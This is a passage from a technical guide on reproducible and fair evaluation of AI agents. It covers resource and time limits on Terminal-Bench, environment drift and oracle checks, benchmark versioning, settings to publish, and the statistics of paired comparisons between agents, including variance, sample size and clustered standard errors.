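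As with calls missing from a recording, testers should report the failed checks for each arm instead of dropping those trials, because one agent may cause more simulator errors by asking confusing questions.

A language model can instead write a mock tool's code once, before testing begins. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Persona* for applications such as Slack and Instagram. They sent valid calls to the real tools from test accounts, then had a model create invalid versions with missing fields, wrong types or contradictory values. A model then used the recorded responses to write Python programs that check each call and store changes. The programs run without the model during a trial, so they add no sampling noise. This method requires accounts at the start, unlike simulation from documentation, but Wang and colleagues point out that documentation often omits hidden restrictions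 and error handling.

Making a simulated customer behave more like a real one is difficult. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt using their findings about real people and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to real people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The researchers recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

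## Hardware limits, timeouts and outdated dependencies

A snapshot gives every trial the same files, but an agent that writes and runs programs also needs memory, processor time and often packages from the internet. If one tester's machine has less memory, or a package has changed since the benchmark came out, the agent is taking a different test even though the task description is the same.

Much of the evidence on these problems comes from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks such as compiling old software or fitting a statistical model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. In a ranking from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the top ten entries scored between 77.3% and 84.7%, so a few percentage points can move an agent several places.

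### Memory and the kill threshold

Testers usually run each trial in a container and set its guaranteed memory allocation, which the system reserves for it, and its kill threshold, the memory use at which the system stops it. If a task specifies 2 GB and the tester uses that figure for both, a brief peak of 2.1 GB ends the trial, even if the agent was about to succeed. With a threshold of 6 GB, three times the specification, the same peak does not end the trial.

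Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes this problem in the company's own runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic had used each task's specification for both values, while the leaderboard's hosting provider let containers exceed it temporarily. The company then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from the strict one to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

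| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the hardware limits, up to three times the specification, mainly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly rose, because most agents that crashed under the strict limit were not on the way to a correct solution. The test can't rule out a small real gain, though, and a gain of two points would matter among the top ten.

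Beyond that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every trial that no longer hit an error had succeeded, those trials would explain less than half of the gain. The rest probably came from agents that used the extra resources to try approaches that need a lot of memory.

One task, which requires fitting a Bayesian network, shows how resource limits can favour one model over another. Some models begin by installing a large set of Python data science packages. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and succeed under either limit. Both abilities are worth testing, but readers can't tell from a single score which one the limits favoured.

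The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and raised the memory to as much as five times the baseline. Scores rose with each increase, for a total gain of 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no margin of error for that figure, so part of the gain may be chance. It found the same pattern on Terminal-Bench with several of its own models, but it has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

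Anthropic recommends that benchmark designers specify both values for each task and choose the threshold by experiment, so that scores at the two values differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the specification met this condition and removed about two thirds of the errors. The company also advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless testers have documented and matched their settings.

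### Time limits

An agent that would eventually solve a task still fails if it runs out of time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that timeouts ended more than half of the failed trials on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

The researchers also compared two harnesses with the same models. At the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard one. That gap closed when they allowed up to 32 times as long, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. The original difference came mostly from speed, so a tester who saw only the normal scores could wrongly conclude that Codex enabled the model to solve harder problems. Testers can measure speed separately, since it still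 matters to someone waiting for a result.

Time limits can make a newer model look worse than its predecessor. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below GPT-5 Codex on the official leaderboard. In Transluce's rerun, the gap was 11.4 points, and the newer model timed out in 49% of trials, compared with 29% for the older one. The newer model more often started long processes, such as training a model or cracking a password, and the prompt didn't mention a time limit.

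On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 7 points higher. This suggests that timeouts caused the decline but doesn't prove it, because the comparison leaves out the tasks that take longest. Rerunning both models with a longer limit would be a stronger test. Terminal-Bench has since added the time limit to the agent's instructions, starting with version 3.0.

With a fixed time limit, as in *Gaia2*'s timed scenarios, scores also depend on how busy the model provider's servers are. An agent can complete 45 rounds in 15 minutes if each takes 20 seconds, but only 30 if each takes 30 seconds. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably for this reason, though it has not measured the effect. Providers can also change their speed after a test, a limitation that *cua-speedrun* notes for its measured times on desktop tasks. A limit on the number of steps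 does not depend on server speed. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) limits each task to both 250 steps and two hours.

Testers sometimes change a limit without realising that it affects the comparison. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that would have put its agent OB-1 first, but the company had set a 30-minute limit for every task. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, most of which normally allow 5 minutes, and shortened it for 3. The organisers removed the score and asked for a new one, and OB-1 still came first with the correct limits.

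### How to count a trial that breaks off

Two teams with identical limits can still get different scores if they treat interrupted trials differently. Suppose 100 trials produce 60 successes, 20 wrong answers, 10 timeouts and 10 crashes of the testing system, and one of the agents that timed out had already produced a correct solution. A team that grades the work left by timed-out agents and drops the crashes reports 61 successes in 90 trials, or 68%. A team that counts every timeout and crash as a failure reports 60%.

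Published evaluations score timeouts differently. *Timeout Cascades* counts every timeout as a failure. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out trials that Buchanan and colleagues examined passed. They excluded infrastructure errors, about 27% of all trials, from their breakdown of failures.

Excluding errors is fair only if the agent didn't cause them. An agent that keeps exhausting its memory would benefit if the tester dropped those trials. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on making programs faster, therefore excludes trials interrupted by an outside failure, such as an outage at the model provider, but still grades trials in which the agent used too much memory.

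### Why a saved environment goes out of date

Many benchmarks distribute their environments with Docker, a program that builds an image from a written recipe and runs containers from it. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that the most commonly documented problem is a change outside the recipe. If the recipe specifies the latest version of a package, builds in March and September can produce different images, and the later build may fail. The hosting service may also delete a base image that the recipe uses if nobody has downloaded it for a long time.

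Distributing the finished image avoids rebuilding it, but the environment can still drift if anything in the trial uses the internet. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with finished images, yet nine tasks changed because they depended on outside resources, according to the release note for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, gives examples from several benchmarks. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task request a page from w3.org, but the site now refuses the request, so a correct repair fails. Eight other tasks rely on httpbin.org, a public site for testing web requests, which can return errors when it is busy. Poolside ran its own substitute for httpbin.org alongside each trial.

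The number of trials run at once can also affect results. Package registries limit download rates, so a team that runs hundreds of trials in parallel may be refused downloads that a team running ten would get. For seven Terminal-Bench tasks, Poolside stored copies of all the outside packages and files on its own systems. It also added retries for services that often fail.

A stored copy doesn't remove every difference between machines. In one SWE-bench Multilingual task, a test expects an error when a connection closes too early, but the operating system kernel in Poolside's containers returned success, so the test failed before any agent touched the code. Poolside changed the test to accept both results.

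The strictest remedy is to remove network access. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) installs everything the tests need while building the image, then disables the network before running them. This works for program repair but not for tasks that require the agent to look something up. Dependencies pinned to one version also stop receiving security updates unless somebody maintains them, although this probably matters less in an isolated container that the tester deletes after an hour.

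### The oracle check

Someone has to notice that a task has drifted before they can repair it. A low score is poor evidence, since it could also mean that the task is hard. Buchanan and colleagues therefore use the oracle, a reference solution that comes with each task:

1. The system builds the task's environment again.
2. It runs the reference solution in that environment, with no agent involved.
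3. It runs the grader on the result. If the grader rejects a solution that it accepted at release, the task, its resources or something outside it has probably changed.

This check is more reliable than asking language models to review the task. Three inexpensive models classified the defects in all 89 tasks, and their agreement on which tasks had drifted was only 0.21 to 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

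The check also shows whether the resource limits are high enough. When a limit was too tight, Buchanan and colleagues generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. For example, a task that needed 4 GB would get at least 6 GB. They kept the margin small because the limits are part of the task's difficulty.

An oracle check can miss drift that affects only other solutions. If the reference solution uses one package and most agents use another, the agents' package can break without the check failing. A single run can also miss faults that appear only under load. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an account by one of the benchmark's reviewers, describes running reference solutions in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that one clean run did not.

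Buchanan and colleagues list 12 drifted tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Poolside lists 9, but only 4 tasks are on both lists. The teams may have classified the same faults differently or checked the tasks at different times, so neither list is likely to be complete.

### What the repairs changed

Buchanan and colleagues combined the oracle check with reports from users and reviews by models and people. They found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair, and the benchmark's maintainers released the corrected set as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some tasks had more than one type of defect.

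| Defect | Tasks | Share of the 28 |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions and the grader disagreed | 16 | 57% |
| Something outside the task had drifted | 12 | 43% |
| The environment or its resources were inadequate | 8 | 29% |

The researchers then ran 19 agents on both versions. Most scores rose, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12 points. The two weakest agents did slightly worse. The ranking changed little. No agent moved more than three places, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean the same order. Old results therefore still separate strong agents from weak ones but are less reliable for comparing agents with similar scores.

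Most of the improvement came from corrected graders. In one task, the agent had to write a file that works as both a Python and a C program. The old grader required this to be the only file in the folder, so it rejected agents that had compiled the program to test it. After the repair, the success rate rose from 5% to 80%. Five tasks with corrected graders accounted for about 63% of the total change in success rates among the repaired tasks.

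Repairing drift had much less effect on scores. Drift was the only defect in eight tasks, and after the repair the average success rate rose in one, stayed the same in one and fell in six. Most changes were about 5 points or less and could easily be due to chance. For five of the eight tasks, Buchanan and colleagues list changes only to the reference solution, which agents never see. One of these five still had the largest fall, from 53.3% to 36.7%. Drift had raised this task's score, because a faulty build left the grader without the correct answer and it accepted wrong ones.

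Failed trials also cost money. An earlier conference version of the study, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found that 28.8% of the tokens agents used in failed trials of the repaired tasks went toward work that version 2.1 accepts as correct.

Different fixes for the same defect can produce different tests. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had already published its own corrected version of the benchmark. Where the instructions and the grader conflicted, Z.ai changed the instructions to state what the grader checks, which can give away part of the solution. The maintainers of version 2.1 more often changed the grader to accept any correct solution. Z.ai also adapted the images to Claude Code, and reports that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Anyone reporting a score on "corrected" Terminal-Bench 2.0 therefore needs to name the correction.

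### Version numbers that show which results still count

Terminal-Bench's maintainers now expect to keep repairing it. Version 4.0, from August 2026, removed 8 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and fixed 19 others. To set new limits, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then choosing settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

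The longer limit makes it easier to tell whether an agent can do the work at all, but the score no longer measures speed. Other limits can still affect the result. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its maximum output length. The maintainers think that turning on a setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but they had not done so for this run.

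Each version has a number with three parts, and the part that changes shows what to do with earlier results.

| New version after 4.0.0 | Typical change | Earlier trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0 | New tasks, reworded instructions, more memory | Rerun the agent |
| 4.1.0 | A grader that accepts another correct answer | Regrade the saved work |
| 4.0.1 | Better documentation, a package fixed at one version | Reuse the old grades |

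Since version 3.0, the grader has run in a separate container from the agent, and the system saves the files that pass between them. A tester can therefore run a new grader on those files without paying for the model again.

Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that individual tasks have version numbers too, so a new release doesn't always require a complete rerun. Suppose a benchmark has 66 tasks with 5 trials each. If an update changes the environment of 5 tasks and the graders of 10 others, the tester reruns 25 trials, regrades 50 and reuses the remaining 255. Version 4.0 changed resources throughout the benchmark, so it required new trials.

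The system classifies fixing a package at one version as the smallest kind of change, but reusing old trials is safe only if they ran with that version or one that behaves the same. A partial rerun also combines trials from different dates, and a hosted model may have changed in between. Publishing the date of each trial would let readers check for this.

### Settings to publish

Two results from 2026 show that companies can run the same benchmark under very different conditions. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic specified in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.6 that it used the Terminus-2 harness, the normal resources with a threshold of three times that amount, and 5 to 15 trials per task. Poolside gave each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task 32 processor cores, 48 GB of memory and three hours. It ran the benchmark four times and published a list of its repairs, but it compared its models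 with scores other companies had obtained under their own settings. Both companies disclosed their conditions, so readers can at least see that the scores aren't directly comparable.

Software can record many of these details automatically. Harbor, the system that runs Terminal-Bench, publishes records that include the harness version, errors, running time and cost for each task. In one record, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code 2.1.123 averaged a score of 0.60 on a task over five trials, three of which ended in errors.

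The table lists what another team needs to repeat a result. Even with all of it, the team can't recreate how fast a provider's servers ran on a past date, so repeating the test at several times of day is still useful.

| Setting | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The full version number, any local repairs and any omitted tasks. OpenAI, for example, ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. |
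| Model | The exact version, provider, sampling and reasoning settings, and maximum output length. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark on operating computer systems, excludes services that choose a model automatically, because their choice can change without notice. |
| Harness | The name, version and any changed settings |
| Resources | Processor cores, memory and storage for each task, with both the guaranteed allocation and the kill threshold |
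| Machine | The processor type, operating system, container software or hosting provider, and number of trials running at once |
| Limits | The maximum time, steps and tokens, and whether the agent knows them |
| Software and network | The exact image, package versions, stored copies of outside files, and which internet addresses the agent and the grader can reach |
| Trials | The number per task, with their dates and times |
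| Interrupted trials | The number of timeouts, memory failures and provider errors for each agent, and whether the tester graded, repeated or excluded them |

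## Comparing two agents fairly

Suppose the online shop already uses refund agent A and is considering a replacement, B. It has frozen the environment and recorded every setting, and B scores 5 points higher. Whether this gap means B is better depends on what differs between the two arms of the comparison, how the shop ran them, and how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Model, harness or complete agent

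Because an agent combines a model and a harness, a comparison of A and B can answer three different questions.

| Question | Same in both arms | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Which model works better in this harness? | Harness, including its prompts, tool definitions and memory handling | Model |
| Which harness works better with this model? | Model version and sampling settings | Harness |
| Which complete agent should the shop buy? | Only the conditions outside the agent | Model and harness |

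In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for answering the first question. They compare it to testing graphics chips, where every chip runs with the same computer, driver and workload. Agent benchmarks usually come with their own harnesses, which differ in ways that can change a model's score. One tool-use benchmark gives the model about 200 words of instructions, while the general-purpose harness smolagents gives it about 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure. Harnesses also differ in whether they delete or summarise the oldest messages when a conversation becomes too long, and in whether they reject or repair a tool call with a stray comma.

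Under the proposal, benchmark designers supply instructions with an automatic test of success, tools with declared arguments and side effects, and an environment that testers can reset to a fixed version. A common harness then handles the model interface, memory and tool calls the same way for every model. The standard also has version numbers, and testers do not directly compare scores from different versions of it.

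In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) put a similar proposal into practice. They moved seven benchmarks into one harness, kept each benchmark's own success criteria, and gave every task an isolated environment. Testers can run web tasks on saved pages instead of the live web. After the move, some scores rose and others fell, and the ranking of two older models reversed on the retail tasks of τ-bench.

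| Model | Published score (%) | Score in the common harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |

The harness may not explain the whole change, because the published scores come from earlier tests that may also have used different model versions and simulated customers. After reading trajectories, the researchers suggest that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its tool calls or broke the required format. If so, the harness suited one model better even though it treated both identically. *UniACE* therefore reports the harness as a condition of the result and does not claim to remove its influence.

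A tester can measure this influence by running each model in more than one harness. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 32.1 points in nano-agent but by only 0.5 points in R2E-Gym. The average lead of about 16 points is far from the result in either harness, so it is better to report the two results separately.

A common harness is the wrong choice for the third question. If the shop buys B as a finished product, replacing B's harness would test an agent that the shop will never use. Zhu, Sun and colleagues make the same distinction and let products such as Claude Code and Codex differ in every component.

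### What the arms must share

For any fair comparison, both agents need the same tasks, environment snapshot, tool versions, permissions and grader. Using the same task names doesn't guarantee this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which one arm would have received the original code repository and the other a transformed copy. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the two arms would have started from different states, even though their task names matched.

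Software can catch such mistakes. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, saves a fingerprint of the test code, seed and schedule of environment changes at the start of each run, and compares only runs whose fingerprints match.

Budgets also have to match, but there are several ways to measure them. Under a 20-step limit, a harness that sends five commands per step can do more than a harness that sends one. An equal token limit favors an agent that writes briefly. For a buyer, equal cost or equal time is usually the fairest limit. Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting correctness, number of steps, token cost and response time separately, and calling one model strictly better only if it wins on all four.

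Retries can make equally good agents look very different. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and a reliable check identifies failures, an agent with one retry succeeds 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). The tester should allow retries that are part of the product and count their cost, but if the tester's own software supplies them, both agents should get them. Jarmak cites 2024 work by Kapoor and colleagues in which retrying a model matched more complex agents on short programming tasks at a fraction of their cost. A new harness should therefore also be compared with a simple baseline that spends the same budget on retries.

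To learn whether a new tool helps, the shop also has to check that the agent uses it. Jarmak found a candidate task on which an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. The task couldn't be used to measure the tool's effect, so Jarmak removed it from that comparison. The safest time to remove such tasks is after a pilot, because a tester who decides after seeing the results can easily drop the tasks that the favoured arm lost.

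### Order, timing and interrupted trials

Running all of A's trials before B's exposes the comparison to drift. Suppose the model provider's servers slow down during the afternoon, and each later time slot lowers both agents' success rates by one percentage point. In the order A, A, B, B, the average slot is 1.5 for A and 3.5 for B, which gives A a false lead of 2 percentage points. In the order A, B, B, A, both agents have an average slot of 2.5, so the steady decline cancels out.

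Drift is rarely so regular, so a tester can run the two arms of each task close together and randomize which goes first. Differences between machines also need to be controlled. In *ERRAND*, both arms run on the same machine for a given seed, and the machines rotate from seed to seed, so a slow machine affects both arms.

The tester should also decide before the first trial how to count infrastructure failures, because someone who chose the rule after seeing the results could decide whether one agent beats the other. Suppose both agents succeed in 60% of the trials that finish, but outages interrupt 5% of A's trials and 1% of B's. If the tester counts interrupted trials as failures, A scores 57.0% and B scores 59.4%. If the tester excludes them, both score 60%.

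Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, set a limit of 120 seconds per question and counted every timeout and unrecoverable error as a wrong answer. This rule is simple and matches what a user would experience, but it blames the agent for outages at the provider. A more precise rule for the shop would be:

1. A program classifies each interruption from the log, before anyone sees the grades.
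2. If the cause lay outside the agent, the tester repeats the trial in both arms, up to a fixed number of times.
3. If the agent used too much time or memory, the original result stands.
4. The tester reports the number of interruptions of each type for each arm.

Comparing agent A with itself, using the complete procedure, is a useful check before comparing it with agent B. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, in which no true difference exists. A large gap would suggest a fault in the scheduling, the resets or the analysis, although at a 5% significance threshold about one such test in 20 will show a significant gap by chance.

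### The variance of a paired difference

A paired comparison subtracts one agent's results from the other's on each task. Suppose agents A and B each run *m* trials on each of *N* tasks. Let *aᵢ* be A's chance of success on task *i*, *bᵢ* be B's, and *dᵢ* = *bᵢ* − *aᵢ* be the true difference. The estimated difference, *D*, is the average over tasks of B's observed success rate minus A's.

Its variance has two sources:

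1. On a given task, A's observed success rate varies by chance, with variance *aᵢ*(1 − *aᵢ*)/*m*. B's has variance *bᵢ*(1 − *bᵢ*)/*m*. The two agents' trials are independent, so these variances add.
2. The true difference *dᵢ* changes from task to task. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger set, a different sample would give a different average. This contributes Var(*d*).

For one randomly chosen task, the law of total variance says that the variance of the observed difference is Var(*d*) plus the average of the first part. Averaging over *N* independent tasks divides the total by *N*:

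Var(*D*) = [Var(*d*) + mean *a*(1 − *a*)/*m* + mean *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*] / *N*

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives an equivalent formula for language models in general. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

In an unpaired comparison, each agent's overall score also depends on how hard its tasks happen to be. The first term becomes Var(*a*) + Var(*b*), which is usually much larger, because

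Var(*d*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive when both agents find the same tasks easy. Pairing then removes most of the variation due to difficulty.

Suppose the shop has 200 tasks, each agent runs four trials per task, and *p* is an agent's chance of success on a task. For each agent, *p*(1 − *p*) has a mean of 0.12 across tasks and *p* has a variance of 0.13. The difference between the two agents' values of *p* on the same task has a standard deviation of 0.15.

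- Paired: (0.15² + 0.12/4 + 0.12/4)/200 = 0.0825/200, so the standard error is 2.0 points.
- Unpaired: (0.13 + 0.13 + 0.12/4 + 0.12/4)/200 = 0.32/200, so the standard error is 4.0 points.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. For B's 5-point lead, the same trials give an interval from 1 to 9 points with pairing and from −3 to 13 without. The shop can therefore conclude that B is better only if it uses pairing.

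The table shows how the standard error changes with the number of trials.

| Trials per task in each arm | Paired (points) | Unpaired (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.1 | 3.6 |

Extra trials help much more in a paired comparison than in an unpaired one, where most of the noise comes from differences in task difficulty that extra trials can't remove. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern in real results. On SWE-bench Verified, a paired comparison of two models during training gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each model's results over five successive training checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

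Wang also examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one trial per task, the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the model's overall success rate. For 200 tasks and a 50% success rate this gives 3.5 points, almost the same as the first row of the table. The rule comes from tests of correctness and may be less accurate for two agents with very different harnesses, because they may differ more in which tasks they fail.

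The shop can estimate the standard error without knowing the true probabilities. It subtracts one agent's success rate from the other's on each task, then divides the standard deviation of the 200 differences by √200. This standard deviation already includes both sources of variation.

With only one trial per arm, McNemar's test gives a quick answer. It ignores tasks on which both agents passed or both failed. If only B solved 31 tasks and only A solved 21, the test statistic is

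(|31 − 21| − 1)² / (31 + 21) = 1.6

This is below the usual threshold of 3.84, so a 5-point lead from single trials could easily be due to chance.

An example from Jarmak shows how misleading one trial per task can be. On a set of five coding tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a lead of 0.300 on a single task. After three repeats of each configuration, the overall lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The lead on that task disappeared.

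### Whether the claim covers other tasks

The term Var(*d*) belongs in the formula only if the shop wants to draw conclusions about tasks outside the test. If the claim covers only these 200 tasks, their difficulty is fixed and only the trials vary. The standard error in the example then falls from 2.0 points to 1.7, the square root of 0.06/200.

In Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions, the aim is to answer those particular questions. A regression test may be similar, if the shop has listed every type of refund it handles and wants to know whether B still completes each one. Most benchmarks, however, are meant to predict performance on other tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on the given questions benchmark accuracy and performance beyond them generalized accuracy. Its report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the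 AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, uses explicit statistical models that also estimate how hard each question is and how much each source contributes to the variance.

Whether a published lead is convincing can depend on this distinction. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points. The run-to-run intervals imply that the lead was between roughly 1.2 and 6.0 points, so Opus 5.5 did better on those 100 tasks. If the true differences between the models vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the shop's example, the range for similar new tasks is about −0.2 to 7.4 points. Because that range includes zero, the lead would be weak evidence about other programming work.

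Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise between trials. If a model's chance of being right on a set of yes-or-no questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance across questions is 1/12 and the average variance between trials is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its chance of being right becomes either 0 or 1 on every question. The trial noise disappears, but the variance across questions rises to 1/4. The total is the same as for one sampled trial, and repeating the trials can no longer reduce it.

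### How many tasks and trials

The number of tasks should depend on the smallest improvement that would change the shop's decision. If switching to B is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 5 points, the test needs a good chance of detecting a gain of that size. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. The required number of tasks is then

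*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [Var(*d*) + mean *a*(1 − *a*)/*m* + mean *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*] / δ²

where δ is the smallest gain of interest. The first factor is about 7.85. With the shop's figures and four trials per arm, a 5-point gain needs 7.85 × 0.0825/0.05², or about 260 tasks, and a 3-point gain needs about 720.

The formula can also give the smallest gain that a given number of tasks can reliably detect. This is 5.7 points for the shop's 200 tasks and about 11 points for 50 tasks. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice that 20 to 50 tasks are enough early in development, when each change to an agent tends to have a large effect.

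A test that is too small also exaggerates the gains it does detect. Suppose B's true advantage and the standard error are both 2 points. A result counts as significant only if it exceeds about 4 points, so any significant lead for B will be at least twice its true size.

For a fixed number of trials, adding tasks reduces noise more than repeating them. With 800 trials per arm, the standard error in the example is 2.7 points for 50 tasks with 16 trials each, 2.0 for 200 tasks with 4, and 1.8 for 800 tasks with 1. Mustahsan and colleagues prove this in general for a single agent's score, assuming that more tasks are available. Once the shop has used all its tasks, repetition is the only way to reduce the noise. Measuring consistency also requires repetition.

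When a benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, testers often ask how many complete runs they need. Bjarnason and colleagues give the formula

*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between complete runs and *n* is the number of runs per arm. They found a median σ of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a 2-point gain then takes 9 runs per arm, and a 1-point gain takes 36. With 500 tasks, 36 runs are 18,000 trials for each agent.

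These numbers apply only to claims about the same 500 tasks, because the variation between runs doesn't include Var(*d*). If the true differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, nine runs per arm would detect a general 2-point gain only about 54% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 76 runs per arm. Detecting a general 1-point gain 80% of the time would require more tasks, because the choice of 500 tasks alone contributes a standard error of 0.67 points, which more runs can't reduce.

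The value of σ should come from the results on individual tasks. Wang shows that the spread of a few total scores is a very imprecise estimate. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on the variation within each task.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two agents are equally good. To show that, the shop has to decide in advance how large a difference it would ignore, for example 3 points either way, and then check whether the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within those limits. With a standard error of 2.0 points, the interval is about 8 points wide, so it cannot fit within a 6-point range. The shop would need a larger test to show that a cheaper agent is as good as A.

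### Related tasks and repeated trials

The formulas above assume that tasks are independent, but benchmark designers often create several tasks from one source. WebArena's 812 tasks, for example, come from 241 templates. An agent that can't handle one template is likely to fail every task made from it, so these 812 tasks provide less information than 812 unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks. For a paired comparison, the tester subtracts the average difference *D* from each task's observed difference, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares and divides by *N*²:

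Var(*D*) = (1/*N*²) Σ꜀ [Σᵢ (*Dᵢ* − *D*)]²

The inner sum covers the tasks in group *c*. If B does unusually well on every variant of one template, the deviations add up before squaring and the variance rises. If the tasks in a group are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

The correction can be large. Miller compared the two kinds of standard error for the scores of Anthropic models on three question-answering benchmarks.

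| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

MGSM repeats the same school mathematics problems in several languages, so its 2,500 questions amount to far fewer independent ones. These figures are for single scores, and the correction may be smaller in a paired comparison if both agents struggle with the same groups of related questions.

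Several trials of one task also form a group. In the shop's example, treating 200 tasks with four trials each as 800 independent results would give a standard error of 1.8 points for agent A's own score, but the correct figure is 2.8. One of the formulas in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper contains this mistake. For GPT-4o on the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, the formula would give an interval of about ±1.4 points, but the paper reports ±8.7, which matches the correct calculation from task averages. Software can apply these corrections automatically. *evalci* (2026), for example, describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

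Mustahsan and colleagues also propose reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

In the shop's example, this ratio is 0.13/(0.13 + 0.12) = 0.52 for each agent. A high value means that most tasks nearly always pass or nearly always fail, so more trials would hardly improve the estimate of that agent's score.

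A higher ICC does not always mean that an agent is more consistent, although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret it that way. An agent that completes every task 90% of the time has an ICC of 0, because its success rate is the same on every task. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent. But the reported figures imply that the variance within a task was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results on the same question varied more. GPT-5 had the higher ICC because its success rates differed widely between questions, while GPT-4o failed nearly all of them.

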